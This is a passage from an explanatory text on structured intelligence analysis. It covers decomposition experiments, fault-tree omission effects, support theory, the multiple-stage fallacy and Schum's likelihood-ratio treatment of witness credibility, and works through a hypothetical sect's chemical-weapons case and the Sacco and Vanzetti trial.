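Mistaking an indicator for a requirement gives her false reassurance. If she assumes that weapons must be guarded, she will judge a sect that hides its weapons in an unlocked barn to be harmless. The opposite mistake is to treat a requirement, such as the materials, as one more indicator. This maps a co-premise as an independent reason, so her case looks as if it would hold without the materials.

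A careful colleague could find these logical errors by reading the map. Psychologists have tested whether a correctly built tree leads people to better estimates.

### Estimating by parts

The usual reason for breaking a problem into parts is that most people can hold only about seven things in working memory at once, as Richards Heuer explains in a chapter the CIA published in 1999. He suggests that readers multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads to feel the limit. Dividing the problem and writing down the parts lets them attend to each in turn.

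Early experiments seemed to support this. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups and asked them to estimate quantities such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. One group estimated each quantity directly, and the other answered questions about its parts. The second group's estimates were more accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about.

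MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helps only with large, unfamiliar numbers. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate each of ten quantities directly or to estimate components that multiply together to give it. The average errors across the 1,078 answers are shown below. An error of 2 means that the estimate was twice or half the true value.

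| Quantity | Error of direct estimates | Error of estimates by parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in the US per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
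| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The true answers in the first six rows are in the millions or billions. People who broke the question into parts did better on five of these, though the difference was statistically clear on only three. The true answers in the last four rows are about 4,000 or less, and they did worse on three of those.

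MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twenty-fold. They got this figure by subtracting one error from the other for each quantity and taking the median difference, so it isn't a ratio. Dividing the errors shows a smaller typical improvement. It was about fifty-fold for car accidents and twenty-fold for the area of the country, but the middle two of the six quantities improved by factors of 6.6 and 1.7, and the estimate for *TV Guide* got worse.

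The Argentine immigrants example shows how decomposition can make an estimate worse. People disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so they were replacing one poor guess with several and multiplying the errors together. Errors in the same direction matter most. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor's later guide, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

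It isn't clear how far this applies to an argument map. The volunteers were estimating amounts, while the analyst is estimating a probability, which can't be wrong by a factor of 93 unless the event is very rare. The large gains probably carry over to questions like the chance of a particular reactor accident, where nobody has a feel for the right order of magnitude, but they may not for the many intelligence questions whose answer lies between "unlikely" and "likely".

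Decomposing a hypothesis surely helps only if the analyst can judge the parts better than the whole. She has a report about the sect's expertise and knows how similar groups have paid for things, so she has some basis for judging those parts. If she has no idea whether Hakka wants chemical weapons, the box for its intentions is still worth drawing because it shows what she needs to find out, but putting a number in it adds little.

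MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people to estimate the whole and each part, then comparing how much their answers vary. An agency that adopted this check would estimate the whole directly if people disagreed less about it than about the parts. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since analysts who have read the same reports may make the same mistake.

People who worked by parts were also a little less sure of themselves. The volunteers estimated the probability that each answer was within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated directly put it at 39% on average and were right 11% of the time, while those who worked by parts put it at 33% and were right 9% of the time. Both groups were badly overconfident, and the second group was less so only because it gave lower probabilities.

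### What a tree leaves out

The researchers supplied the parts in those experiments, but an analyst has to think of them herself. Anyone who reads her map sees only the parts she thought of. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice missing parts.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiment with a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The tree had six main branches, for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw the full tree. A second group saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. Every student had to imagine 100 delays caused by a car that wouldn't start and estimate how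 many each branch would account for. The students were told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have put those failures there too, raising the figure to 46.8%, but their figure was only double the first group's. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, so the battery, the fuel system and the rest of the engine looked much more troublesome to them than to the first group.

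A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The researchers then tested professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, and found them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students.

The experiment compares groups with each other, not with records of real breakdowns, so it doesn't show that the students with the full tree were right. People may also have assumed that the tree included the branches that mattered, which is reasonable for an expert's diagram. But a policymaker who reads an analyst's map will assume the same, so the effect matters even if this assumption explains it.

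A reader of the Hakka tree who sees only the development branch will therefore probably give too little weight to the chance that somebody else supplied the weapons. Adding a box marked "some other way" is good practice, but the students had such a box and still made this mistake, so the analyst has to name the other ways. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference to people's judgments, while splitting one branch into two made it seem more important. An analyst who divides development into four boxes and leaves purchase as one may unintentionally bias the map toward development.

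### The unpacking effect

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) generalize findings like these. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but people give the longer description a higher probability, which is called the *unpacking effect*.

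In their theory, each description has a certain amount of *support*, written s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When somebody judges hypothesis H against an alternative A, the probability she gives is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Hakka has chemical weapons" has a support of 3 and "Hakka has no chemical weapons" has a support of 5. The judged probability of weapons is 3/(3 + 5), or about 38%. If the first hypothesis is rewritten as "Hakka has made, bought, stolen or been given chemical weapons", the list brings more possibilities to mind and its support rises to 5. The judged probability becomes 5/(5 + 5), or 50%, without any new evidence about the sect. Unpacking the other hypothesis has the opposite effect, so an analyst who lists all the innocent reasons for a guarded warehouse will judge weapons less likely.

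The formula also predicts when probabilities will add up to 100%. If people judge H against A and then A against H, the two answers have the same denominator and sum to 100%. With three or more options, the total is usually higher. Suppose three rival explanations each have a support of 4 when named, but any two of them lumped together as "something else" have a support of only 6. Each explanation then gets 4/10, for a total of 120%. In a 2018 experiment, intelligence analysts did much worse than that when judging four mutually exclusive hypotheses.

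People might take the list as a hint, since a researcher who mentions cancer presumably has a reason. Tversky and Koehler removed the hint by asking people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The average answers for the different digits still added up to well over 100%.

Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for just two options sometimes added up to more than 1 and sometimes to less, contrary to support theory, which predicts a sum of exactly 1. Even so, an analyst who breaks her favoured hypothesis into five ways it could be true should break up its main rival just as finely before comparing them.

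The longer list may give the better answer. People who forget about purchase and theft when they judge the short description may estimate too low, and the list corrects them. The car mechanics would presumably have given better answers with the full tree than with half of it. But the unpacking effect means that the probability people assign to a hypothesis can depend on which of several reasonable trees they are shown.

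### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a hypothesis into alternatives tends to push its estimated probability up. Dividing it into requirements can push it down, sometimes absurdly far.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. Trump won the nomination. In 2016 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which somebody lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny answer. He thinks people can do this to almost any claim, including true ones.

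One surprising result doesn't show that Silver's 2% estimate was wrong, since 2% events do happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the same argument, grants that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but finds a mistake in what Silver's figures implied once Trump had passed the early stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then gave him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets gave him about 75%.

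The main error is to ignore that the product rule requires the probability of each stage *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, gives the example of a burglar who has a 90% chance of picking each of the ten locks on a safe. If the locks are independent, he opens the safe with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. People usually guess much higher, which psychologists count as a mistake. Van Gelder suspects that people may be reasoning sensibly about real burglars, since a burglar who has opened nine locks can be expected to open the tenth.

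An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 90% of burglars can open every lock of this type and 10% can open none. Each lock on its own has a 90% chance of opening. The chance that all ten open is also 90%, because a burglar who can open the first lock can open the rest.

Yudkowsky doubts that knowing about conditional probability is enough to estimate the later stages well, since Silver certainly knew about it. People change their minds less when they merely imagine that an unlikely thing has happened than when they have seen it happen, so the probabilities they write down for later stages are still too low.

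Two other errors can push the estimate even lower. The forecaster may list a stage that isn't required, which is the confusion of kinds again. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump collected enough delegates. People are also reluctant to write down probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a claim with a true probability of 90% is divided into 24 requirements, their conditional probabilities have to average about 99.6%. A cautious person who won't go above 95% on any of them ends up with at most 29%, and dividing the claim further would lower the answer again. Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants a low answer has a motive to keep dividing.

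Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far. The product rule is a theorem, so if the inputs are correct conditional probabilities and every stage is required, the product is correct however small it is. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had called an egregious example, replied that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps and that he had considered alternative routes and found them unlikely. He also asked for more cases of people using the method, and evidence of whether it had served them, before anyone called it a fallacy. This is a fair request, because Yudkowsky's case rests on two forecasts, one of them Kaufman's. In the same discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is one person's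 memory, but it fits the experiments on estimating by parts better than Yudkowsky's advice does.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, describes the opposite trick. Someone who wants a claim to look likely lists many ways it could come true, gives each a modest probability, and combines them into a large one. People are again reluctant to write down extreme numbers, so a far-fetched possibility that deserves 0.1% easily gets 5%. Twenty such possibilities, if mutually exclusive, add up to 100%.

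For the Hakka tree, the analyst can guard against most of this by wording each requirement to assume that the earlier ones are met. She asks how likely the sect is to have the production materials if it already has the expertise, and then how likely it is to have the funds given both. The last probability should be high, since a sect that has recruited chemists and bought materials has probably found money. She should also leave out requirements that follow almost automatically from the others.

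The analyst can then estimate the probability of the top hypothesis directly, without looking at the tree, and compare the two answers. In a similar study in 1991, MacGregor and Lichtenstein asked people who had estimated the same quantity by two methods to settle on one figure, and most chose something in between. An analyst would do better to find out why the two answers differ, because a large gap usually means that she left something out of the tree or overlooked it in her direct estimate.

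## Weighing a single item of evidence

The lowest boxes of a map hold evidence, and every judgment higher up depends on how the analyst weighs it. A common mistake is to treat a report of an event as the event itself. An informant who describes a guarded warehouse may be mistaken or lying. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Believability of Evidence*, point out that intelligence sources are imperfect to every possible degree, so evidence of an event doesn't mean that it occurred. Schum writes E for the event and E* for the report of it. The earlier warehouse calculation didn't make this distinction and used E for the report.

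An analyst has to judge three properties of an item of evidence. Its *credibility* is how far she can believe it. Its *relevance* is how strongly it would bear on the claim above it in the tree if it were true. Its *inferential force* is how much it changes or settles her assessment of the hypothesis, given its credibility and relevance.

In the Hakka tree, Boicu and colleagues rate the credibility of the report about the chemistry degree as "very likely", because the source has been accurate before. If the report is true, the sect certainly has a member with the degree, so the report's relevance to that box is "certain". They rate its relevance to the box on expertise as "likely", because a bachelor's course teaches only the basics and this member may never have gone further. For each box, their program takes the weaker of the credibility and relevance ratings as the inferential force.

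Some analysts judge relevance by asking how probable the hypothesis is if the evidence is true, but the answer depends on what they believed beforehand. If an analyst is already 80% sure that the sect Hakka has the expertise, she will still be 80% sure after learning that its members keep bees, and beekeeping would look highly relevant. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem. Sects with and without the expertise are about equally likely to keep bees, so the ratio is about 1 and the beekeeping is practically irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of trial evidence, following work by the law professor Richard Lempert in 1977.

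### What makes a source credible

Few people can judge credibility well as a single impression. Schum, in *Knowledge, probability, and credibility*, treats it as a chain of inference and looks to the law of evidence for the grounds on which to judge each link. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*, list five attributes of a person who reports what he observed himself. They amount to these questions:

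- **Access:** was he in a position to observe what he reports?
- **Understanding:** did he know enough to make sense of it?
- **Honesty:** does he believe what he is telling us?
- **Objectivity:** did he form that belief from what he observed, or from what he expected or hoped to see?
- **Accuracy of observation:** how good were his senses in those conditions?

They call access and understanding the source's *competence*, and use "credibility" only for the other three. Tecuci and colleagues say that analysts often make the basic error of taking a source's competence as evidence of his credibility. A clerk in the sect's office may have excellent access and still be lying, and an honest neighbour may have been in no position to see anything.

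For an object or a document, the main question is *authenticity*, whether it is what it appears to be. Images and recordings also raise questions of accuracy and reliability. Security camera footage may be genuine but too blurred to show a face, and a faulty camera may record the wrong time.

Evidence usually reaches the analyst through other people. If an informant repeats what a friend told him, *TIACRITIS System and Textbook* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2010) calls for assessing the competence and credibility of both the friend and the informant. *Chains of Custody* (Tecuci, Schum and colleagues, 2016) notes that analysts also very rarely see an original item, so they need to know who has handled it. In the Sacco and Vanzetti case, for example, the surgeon who examined the murdered guard scratched a Roman numeral into the base of each bullet he removed. If the prosecutors showed the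 jury the wrong bullet, someone must have copied the mark.

### Evidence about evidence

The answers to such questions are also evidence, but of a different kind. An item is *directly relevant* if a chain of reasoning connects it to a claim in the tree, and *ancillary* if it bears only on the strength of a link in another item's chain.

More than half of the 395 items of evidence in Kadane and Schum's study of the Sacco and Vanzetti case were ancillary, and 169 of the 395 came from after the trial. The study charted all the items in 28 sectors, each covering one issue or line of argument. Neither side at the trial had to spell out its arguments in full, so Kadane and Schum built the chains of reasoning as the prosecutors might have and then looked for the link that each ancillary item bore on.

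Schum describes a sector on whether witnesses saw Sacco at the scene. The prosecution had two main witnesses. Pelser, who worked on the second floor of a shoe factory, testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw Sacco in the street. Wade, who was in the street about 150 feet away, would say only that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco. Four defence witnesses, who had been just across the road, testified that the gunman was not Sacco. A fifth had seen two men, apparently the attackers, by a fence five minutes earlier and testified that Sacco was not one of them.

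Constantino, who worked with Pelser, testified that several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench when the shooting began. Pelser's position matters a great deal to whether he could have seen Sacco, but it has no direct bearing on whether Sacco shot the guard.

Kadane and Schum charted all this by Wigmore's method, which has two stages. The analyst first writes a *key list*, which numbers every proposition in the argument, from the evidence up to the main hypothesis. Wigmore also advised writing down the generalisation that justifies each step. She then draws a chart in which a symbol stands for each proposition and lines run upward from the evidence. A simplified key list for Pelser's testimony might be:

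1. Sacco shot the guard.
2. Sacco was at the scene during the shooting.
3. Pelser testified that he saw Sacco there.
4. Pelser was under a workbench during the shooting.
5. Constantino testified that Pelser dived under a workbench.

On the chart, one line runs from 3 to 2 and another from 2 to 1. A separate line runs from 5 to 4 and then points at the link between 3 and 2 without joining the main chain. That link relies on the generalisation that people who testify to having seen something have usually seen it, and the workbench is a reason to think the generalisation fails here. In a claim-and-reason map, Constantino's testimony would support an inference objection.

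Wigmore marked the strength of each line with symbols that stood for words. He had no rule for combining them, so his charts show where the doubts are but not how much they matter.

### A likelihood ratio for a report

Schum used probability theory to weigh a report as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that Sacco shot the guard, E the event that Sacco was at the scene, and E* Pelser's testimony that Sacco was there. A source's *hit rate*, h, is the probability that the source reports the event if it happened, P(E* | E). The *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that the source reports the event if it did not happen, P(E* | not-E).

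If H is true, the report can come about in two ways. Either the event happened and the source reports it, which has a probability of P(E | H) × h, or it didn't happen and he reports it anyway, which has a probability of [1 − P(E | H)] × f. Adding the two gives

P(E* | H) = P(E | H) × h + [1 − P(E | H)] × f = P(E | H)(h − f) + f

The same reasoning applies if H is false. Dividing one result by the other gives the likelihood ratio for the report:

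P(E* | H) / P(E* | not-H) = [P(E | H)(h − f) + f] / [P(E | not-H)(h − f) + f]

The figures that follow are illustrative and are not Kadane and Schum's estimates. P(E | H) is 1, because Sacco must have been at the scene if he shot the guard. Suppose there was a 10% chance that he was there even if he didn't, and that Pelser's hit rate was 0.8 and his false-positive rate 0.1. Then

P(E* | H) = 1 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8

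P(E* | not-H) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.17

and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.17, or about 4.7. A perfect source, with h = 1 and f = 0, would have given a ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10.

The same analysis applies to the informant's report of the warehouse, which the earlier example gave a probability of 0.6 if Hakka has the weapons and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the informant is as reliable as Pelser, the probability of a guarded warehouse is about 0.71 with weapons and 0.14 without. The guarded warehouse would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, but the report of it has a ratio of only 3.

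Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by f shows that h and f matter only through their ratio, which is 8 for Pelser. A report from a source who misses most of what happens but never invents anything is therefore as good as one from a perfect source. If h equals f, the report is worthless, because the source would be equally likely to make it whether or not it was true. If f is larger than h, his reports are evidence against what they claim, and an analyst who knows this can still learn from them.

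Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, conclude that testimony from a poor observer who is reluctant to give it can be worth as much as the same testimony from a sharp observer who is keen to give it. Suppose a friend of Sacco's would report seeing him with probability 0.16 if he was there and 0.02 if he wasn't. By d′, the usual measure of how well somebody tells two situations apart, she is a much worse observer than Pelser, scoring about 1.1 to his 2.1. But her h/f is also 8, so her testimony against Sacco would have the same ratio of 4.7.

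The formula also shows that an analyst needs better sources for rare events. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, while a rarer event has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. Both have a likelihood ratio of 4 if the analyst knows that they happened. If she has only a report from a source like Pelser, the ratio drops to 2.2 for the more common event and 1.2 for the rarer one, because most reports of an event that hardly ever happens are false alarms.

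### Where the formula fails

The simple formula assumes that a source's hit and false-positive rates are the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is risky in intelligence work, because a group with something to hide has a reason to control what the source reports.

Suppose an informant reports that Hakka's warehouse holds only food. The analyst thinks the probability that it holds only food is 0.3 if the sect has chemical weapons and 0.9 if it doesn't. With the same hit and false-positive rates as before, the report has a probability of 0.31 if H is true and 0.73 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.42, so the report counts against the sect having chemical weapons.

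Now suppose that Hakka would have planted this informant if it had weapons, and that he would then report food 95% of the time, whatever was in the warehouse. If Hakka has no weapons, he is an ordinary source, as before. The ratio becomes 0.95 / 0.73, or 1.3, so his report of food is now weak evidence *for* weapons.

To allow for this, the analyst needs separate hit and false-positive rates for H and for not-H:

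[P(E | H)(h₁ − f₁) + f₁] / [P(E | not-H)(h₂ − f₂) + f₂]

She now has to make six judgments instead of four. Schum and Martin found that even small differences between the two sets of rates can change the likelihood ratio a lot. They also conclude that testimony that the defendant was at the scene need not favour his guilt, even if it favours the claim that he was there and his being there favours his guilt.

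A second-hand report adds a stage to the calculation. Suppose Pelser had not testified himself, and a friend had repeated his account with the same rates, 0.8 for passing on something Pelser told him and 0.1 for making it up. The friend's overall hit rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the overall false-positive rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.7 to 3.0. An analyst who considers only the friend's reliability, and not Pelser's, will overrate the report.

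Analysts can also overlook the absence of an expected report. If a source like Pelser had been at the window and had not reported seeing Sacco, the likelihood ratio would have been (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.24, which is fairly strong evidence of innocence. A truthful "I couldn't tell" has no evidential value, according to Schum and Martin, but the same answer from a witness who is withholding information can be stronger evidence than a definite statement.

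### When two reports overlap

The force of a report also depends on what the analyst already knows. If she fully believes Pelser's testimony that Sacco was there, Wade's testimony that a man who looked like Sacco was there adds nothing, because the first implies the second. Wade's testimony has value only to the extent that Pelser may be wrong.

Let F be the event that a man who looked like Sacco was at the scene, and let F* be Wade's testimony. P(F | E) is 1. Suppose that P(F | not-E) is 0.2, meaning there was a 20% chance that a lookalike was at the scene if Sacco was elsewhere. Assume also that Wade was as good a witness as Pelser. These figures are also invented.

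If Wade were the only witness, the analyst would start from the 10% chance that Sacco was there if he was innocent:

P(F | not-H) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

P(F* | not-H) = 0.28 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.296

Wade's testimony has a probability of 0.8 if Sacco is guilty, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.296, or about 2.7.

If the analyst has already heard Pelser, she has to update the 10%. Assuming that Sacco is innocent, Pelser's testimony raises the probability that he was at the scene to 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47:

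P(F | E*, not-H) = 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.2 = 0.58

P(F* | E*, not-H) = 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.50

Wade's ratio is now 0.8 / 0.50, or about 1.6. The two witnesses together have a ratio of 4.7 × 1.6, or about 7.5. Multiplying their separate ratios would give 12.7, which can't be right, because both witnesses bear on Sacco's guilt only through his presence at the scene, and knowing for certain that he was there would have a ratio of only 10.

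Schum and Martin measure how far one event makes another redundant with the formula

R = 1 − log L(F | E) / log L(F)

where L(F) is the likelihood ratio of F by itself and L(F | E) is its ratio once we know E. R is 0 if E takes nothing away from F, and 1 if F adds nothing to E. Here R is 1, since Sacco's presence guarantees that of a man who looks like him. The same calculation for the two testimonies, which are less certain than the events, gives about 0.53. So Pelser's evidence removes roughly half the weight of Wade's on this scale.

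Items can also strengthen each other. Prosecutors claimed that the fatal bullet came from the Colt pistol Sacco was carrying when police arrested him. This claim isn't very persuasive by itself, because somebody else might have fired the pistol. It matters much more if Sacco fired the pistol during the crime, and Schum notes that the two claims have more force together than separately.

People are bad at noticing overlap without help. Schum and Martin gave 20 students at Rice University written evidence from 12 invented criminal cases over five and a half weeks. In one task, the students estimated a single likelihood ratio for each witness. In another, they estimated the separate probabilities that go into the ratio, and the researchers combined them by formula.

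The cases included four pairs of about equally credible witnesses who testified to the same thing. When the students estimated one ratio per witness, they gave the second witness almost the same weight as the first. Regressing the second weight on the first gave slopes between 0.84 and 1.16, where 1 means full double-counting. When they answered the detailed questions instead, the slopes fell to between 0.17 and 0.66.

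The students were also inconsistent when a second witness contradicted the first. In 57 of 120 such cases, they ignored the second witness or counted him as agreeing when they gave a single ratio, but treated his testimony as pointing the other way in their detailed answers.

No one knows the correct weight for evidence in an invented case, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. The detailed questions also told the students to consider the event in light of the first witness's testimony, which was a strong hint. But an analyst can give herself the same hint by asking what each new report would add if she fully believed the last one.

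### Where the numbers come from

A sceptic could accept the algebra but object that the inputs are guesses. For example, nobody measured Pelser's hit rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces criticism of the use of probability in trials back to Laurence Tribe in 1971, and lists the difficulty of assessing the probabilities among the complaints. Risinger (2013), in *Reservations about likelihood ratios (and some other aspects of forensic 'Bayesianism')*, accepts that all probabilities are in a sense subjective, but stresses the limits of what people can accomplish by invoking subjective ones. The philosopher Mario Bunge went further and called the study of subjective probability academic pseudoscience, arguing that scientists measure genuine probabilities.

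In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, Schum challenges Bunge to show one instance in science that is free from human judgment. This is a weak answer, since every scientist's reliance on judgment doesn't make any particular judgment a good one. His account of the Sacco case offers a stronger argument. The shooting happened once, and nobody can replay that day to count how often Sacco was in the street, so no measured figure could replace the analyst's judgment.

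Schum's main reply is that ancillary evidence gives the estimates a basis. Constantino's testimony shows how this might work. If Pelser was under the workbench, he saw nothing and was equally likely to name Sacco whether or not Sacco was there, say with probability 0.3. If he was at the window, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, as before. An analyst who thinks the two positions equally likely should average the rates, which gives h = 0.55 and f = 0.2 and lowers the likelihood ratio from 4.7 to 2.3.

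This is why Schum insists on keeping ancillary evidence separate from the main chain. If the analyst leaves it out, she has no basis for the rates, and if she puts it in the chain, she needs a very strained argument to connect a workbench with a murder. But his reply only partly answers the objection. Constantino's testimony is a good reason to lower Pelser's ratio, but it doesn't show by how much. The even odds and the 0.3 are also judgments, and another analyst could choose different ones.

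Schum's other tool is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs and seeing how much the answer moves. For Pelser's testimony, with the other inputs held at their original values, the results are:

| Input | Original value | Lower value | Likelihood ratio | Higher value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
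| Chance that Sacco was there if innocent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The analyst should find out how easily Pelser might have named the wrong man. She needn't spend long on how often he would have recognised Sacco, because the hit rate hardly matters over this range.

The ratio is 2.1 if she takes the least favourable value of every input and 9.7 if she takes the most favourable. Pelser's testimony would therefore raise a 20% probability of guilt to between 35% and 71%. She can defend the claim that the testimony counts against Sacco, but not the single figure of 4.7. Even the claim that it counts against him depends on the range she chose. If Pelser was certainly under the workbench, the ratio is 1, and no row of the table includes that possibility.

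## Carrying probabilities up the tree by the rules of probability

Once an analyst has probabilities for the claims at the bottom of her tree, she has to use them to calculate the probabilities of the claims above. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, a Senate inquiry found that in their work on Iraq, American agencies built new assessments on old ones "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", a fault known as layering. Suppose a conclusion depends on three claims all being true, each 80% likely given the ones before it. An analyst who treats each claim as settled will report the conclusion as near certain, but the probability that all three are true is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

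### One step up

Let S be a sub-hypothesis and H the claim above it. H may be true along with S or true without it, and adding the two cases gives

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not-S) × P(not-S)

The result is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it always lies between them. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) proves this in a lemma.

In the Hakka tree, let S be "Hakka has a member with a bachelor's degree in chemistry" and H be "Hakka has the expertise". Suppose S is 90% likely and H is 65% likely if S is true. To calculate P(H), the analyst also needs the probability that the sect has the expertise without such a member, perhaps because it has hired somebody. If she estimates this at 20%, then P(H) = 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 60%.

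Most maps record only the first of these conditional probabilities. Boicu and colleagues, for example, don't ask users how probable the hypothesis is if the evidence is false. The omission matters little when S is nearly certain. With S at 90%, the expertise must be between 58.5% and 68.5% likely, whatever the missing figure is, but with S at 30%, it could be anywhere from 19.5% to 89.5% likely.

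An analyst who just multiplies 0.65 by 0.3 treats the missing figure as zero, which assumes the sect can have the expertise only if S is true. Without that figure, she also can't tell whether S matters at all, which was the problem in the beekeeping example.

### Combining several boxes

For requirements, the product rule applies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the requirements are independent, the conditions make no difference and the analyst can multiply the three separate probabilities.

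The probabilities of alternatives add up if the alternatives exclude one another. If they can overlap, she has to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two independent alternatives have probabilities of 60% and 50%, both are true with probability 30%. Adding 60% and 50% gives 110% because it counts that overlap twice, so the probability that at least one is true is 110% − 30% = 80%.

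If indicators are conditionally independent, each one multiplies the odds on H by its likelihood ratio. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes a test programme that worked this way. The analysts needed a starting estimate of the odds, but after that they judged only the new evidence, and a machine updated the odds after each item.

### The Hakka tree in numbers

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the sect has the expertise with probability 0.65, the production materials with probability 0.75 and the funds with probability 0.65. If the three are independent, it has all of them with probability

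0.65 × 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.32

So each requirement is likely by itself, but the three together are unlikely.

Suppose a sect with all three develops chemical weapons with probability 0.8. This figure has to cover the sect's intentions. Suppose also that a sect that lacks at least one of the three develops them with probability 0.02, perhaps because a foreign sponsor supplies what is missing. Then

P(develops) = 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.27

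The requirements are probably not independent, though, since a sect that has recruited chemists is more likely to find materials and money. Suppose expertise still has a probability of 0.65, but materials have a probability of 0.85 given expertise, and funds 0.85 given both. The probability that the sect has all three is now 0.65 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.47, and the probability that it develops weapons is 0.39.

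The analyst can get this result without changing the probability in any single box. The materials are still 75% likely overall if a sect without the expertise has them 56% of the time. The funds are still 65% likely overall if a sect that lacks the expertise, the materials or both has them 40% of the time. The two versions differ only in how the boxes depend on one another, which an ordinary map doesn't show.

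Suppose a sect that develops chemical weapons has a 50% chance of having succeeded, and a sect that doesn't has a 5% chance of having got them from somebody else. The probability of the top hypothesis, that Hakka has chemical weapons, is then 17% if the requirements are independent and 22% if they are not. The report of the guarded warehouse, with its likelihood ratio of 3, raises these figures to 38% and 46%. On ODNI's scale, 38% is "unlikely" and 46% is "roughly even chance", so the choice of term depends on whether the requirements are assumed to be independent, which the map doesn't show.

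### Evidence must bear on the hypothesis only through the sub-hypothesis

When a report E arrives that bears on S, an analyst would naturally replace P(S) by P(S | E) and leave the two conditional probabilities alone. This is correct if E has no further bearing on H once S is settled. In that case

P(H | E) − P(H) = [P(S | E) − P(S)] × [P(H | S) − P(H | not-S)]

The rise in the probability of H is the rise in the probability of S multiplied by the difference between H's probability when S is true and when S is false. In the independent version of the Hakka tree, a sect develops weapons with probability 0.40 if it has the expertise and 0.02 if it does not. A report that makes the expertise 20 percentage points more likely therefore makes development only about 8 points more likely.

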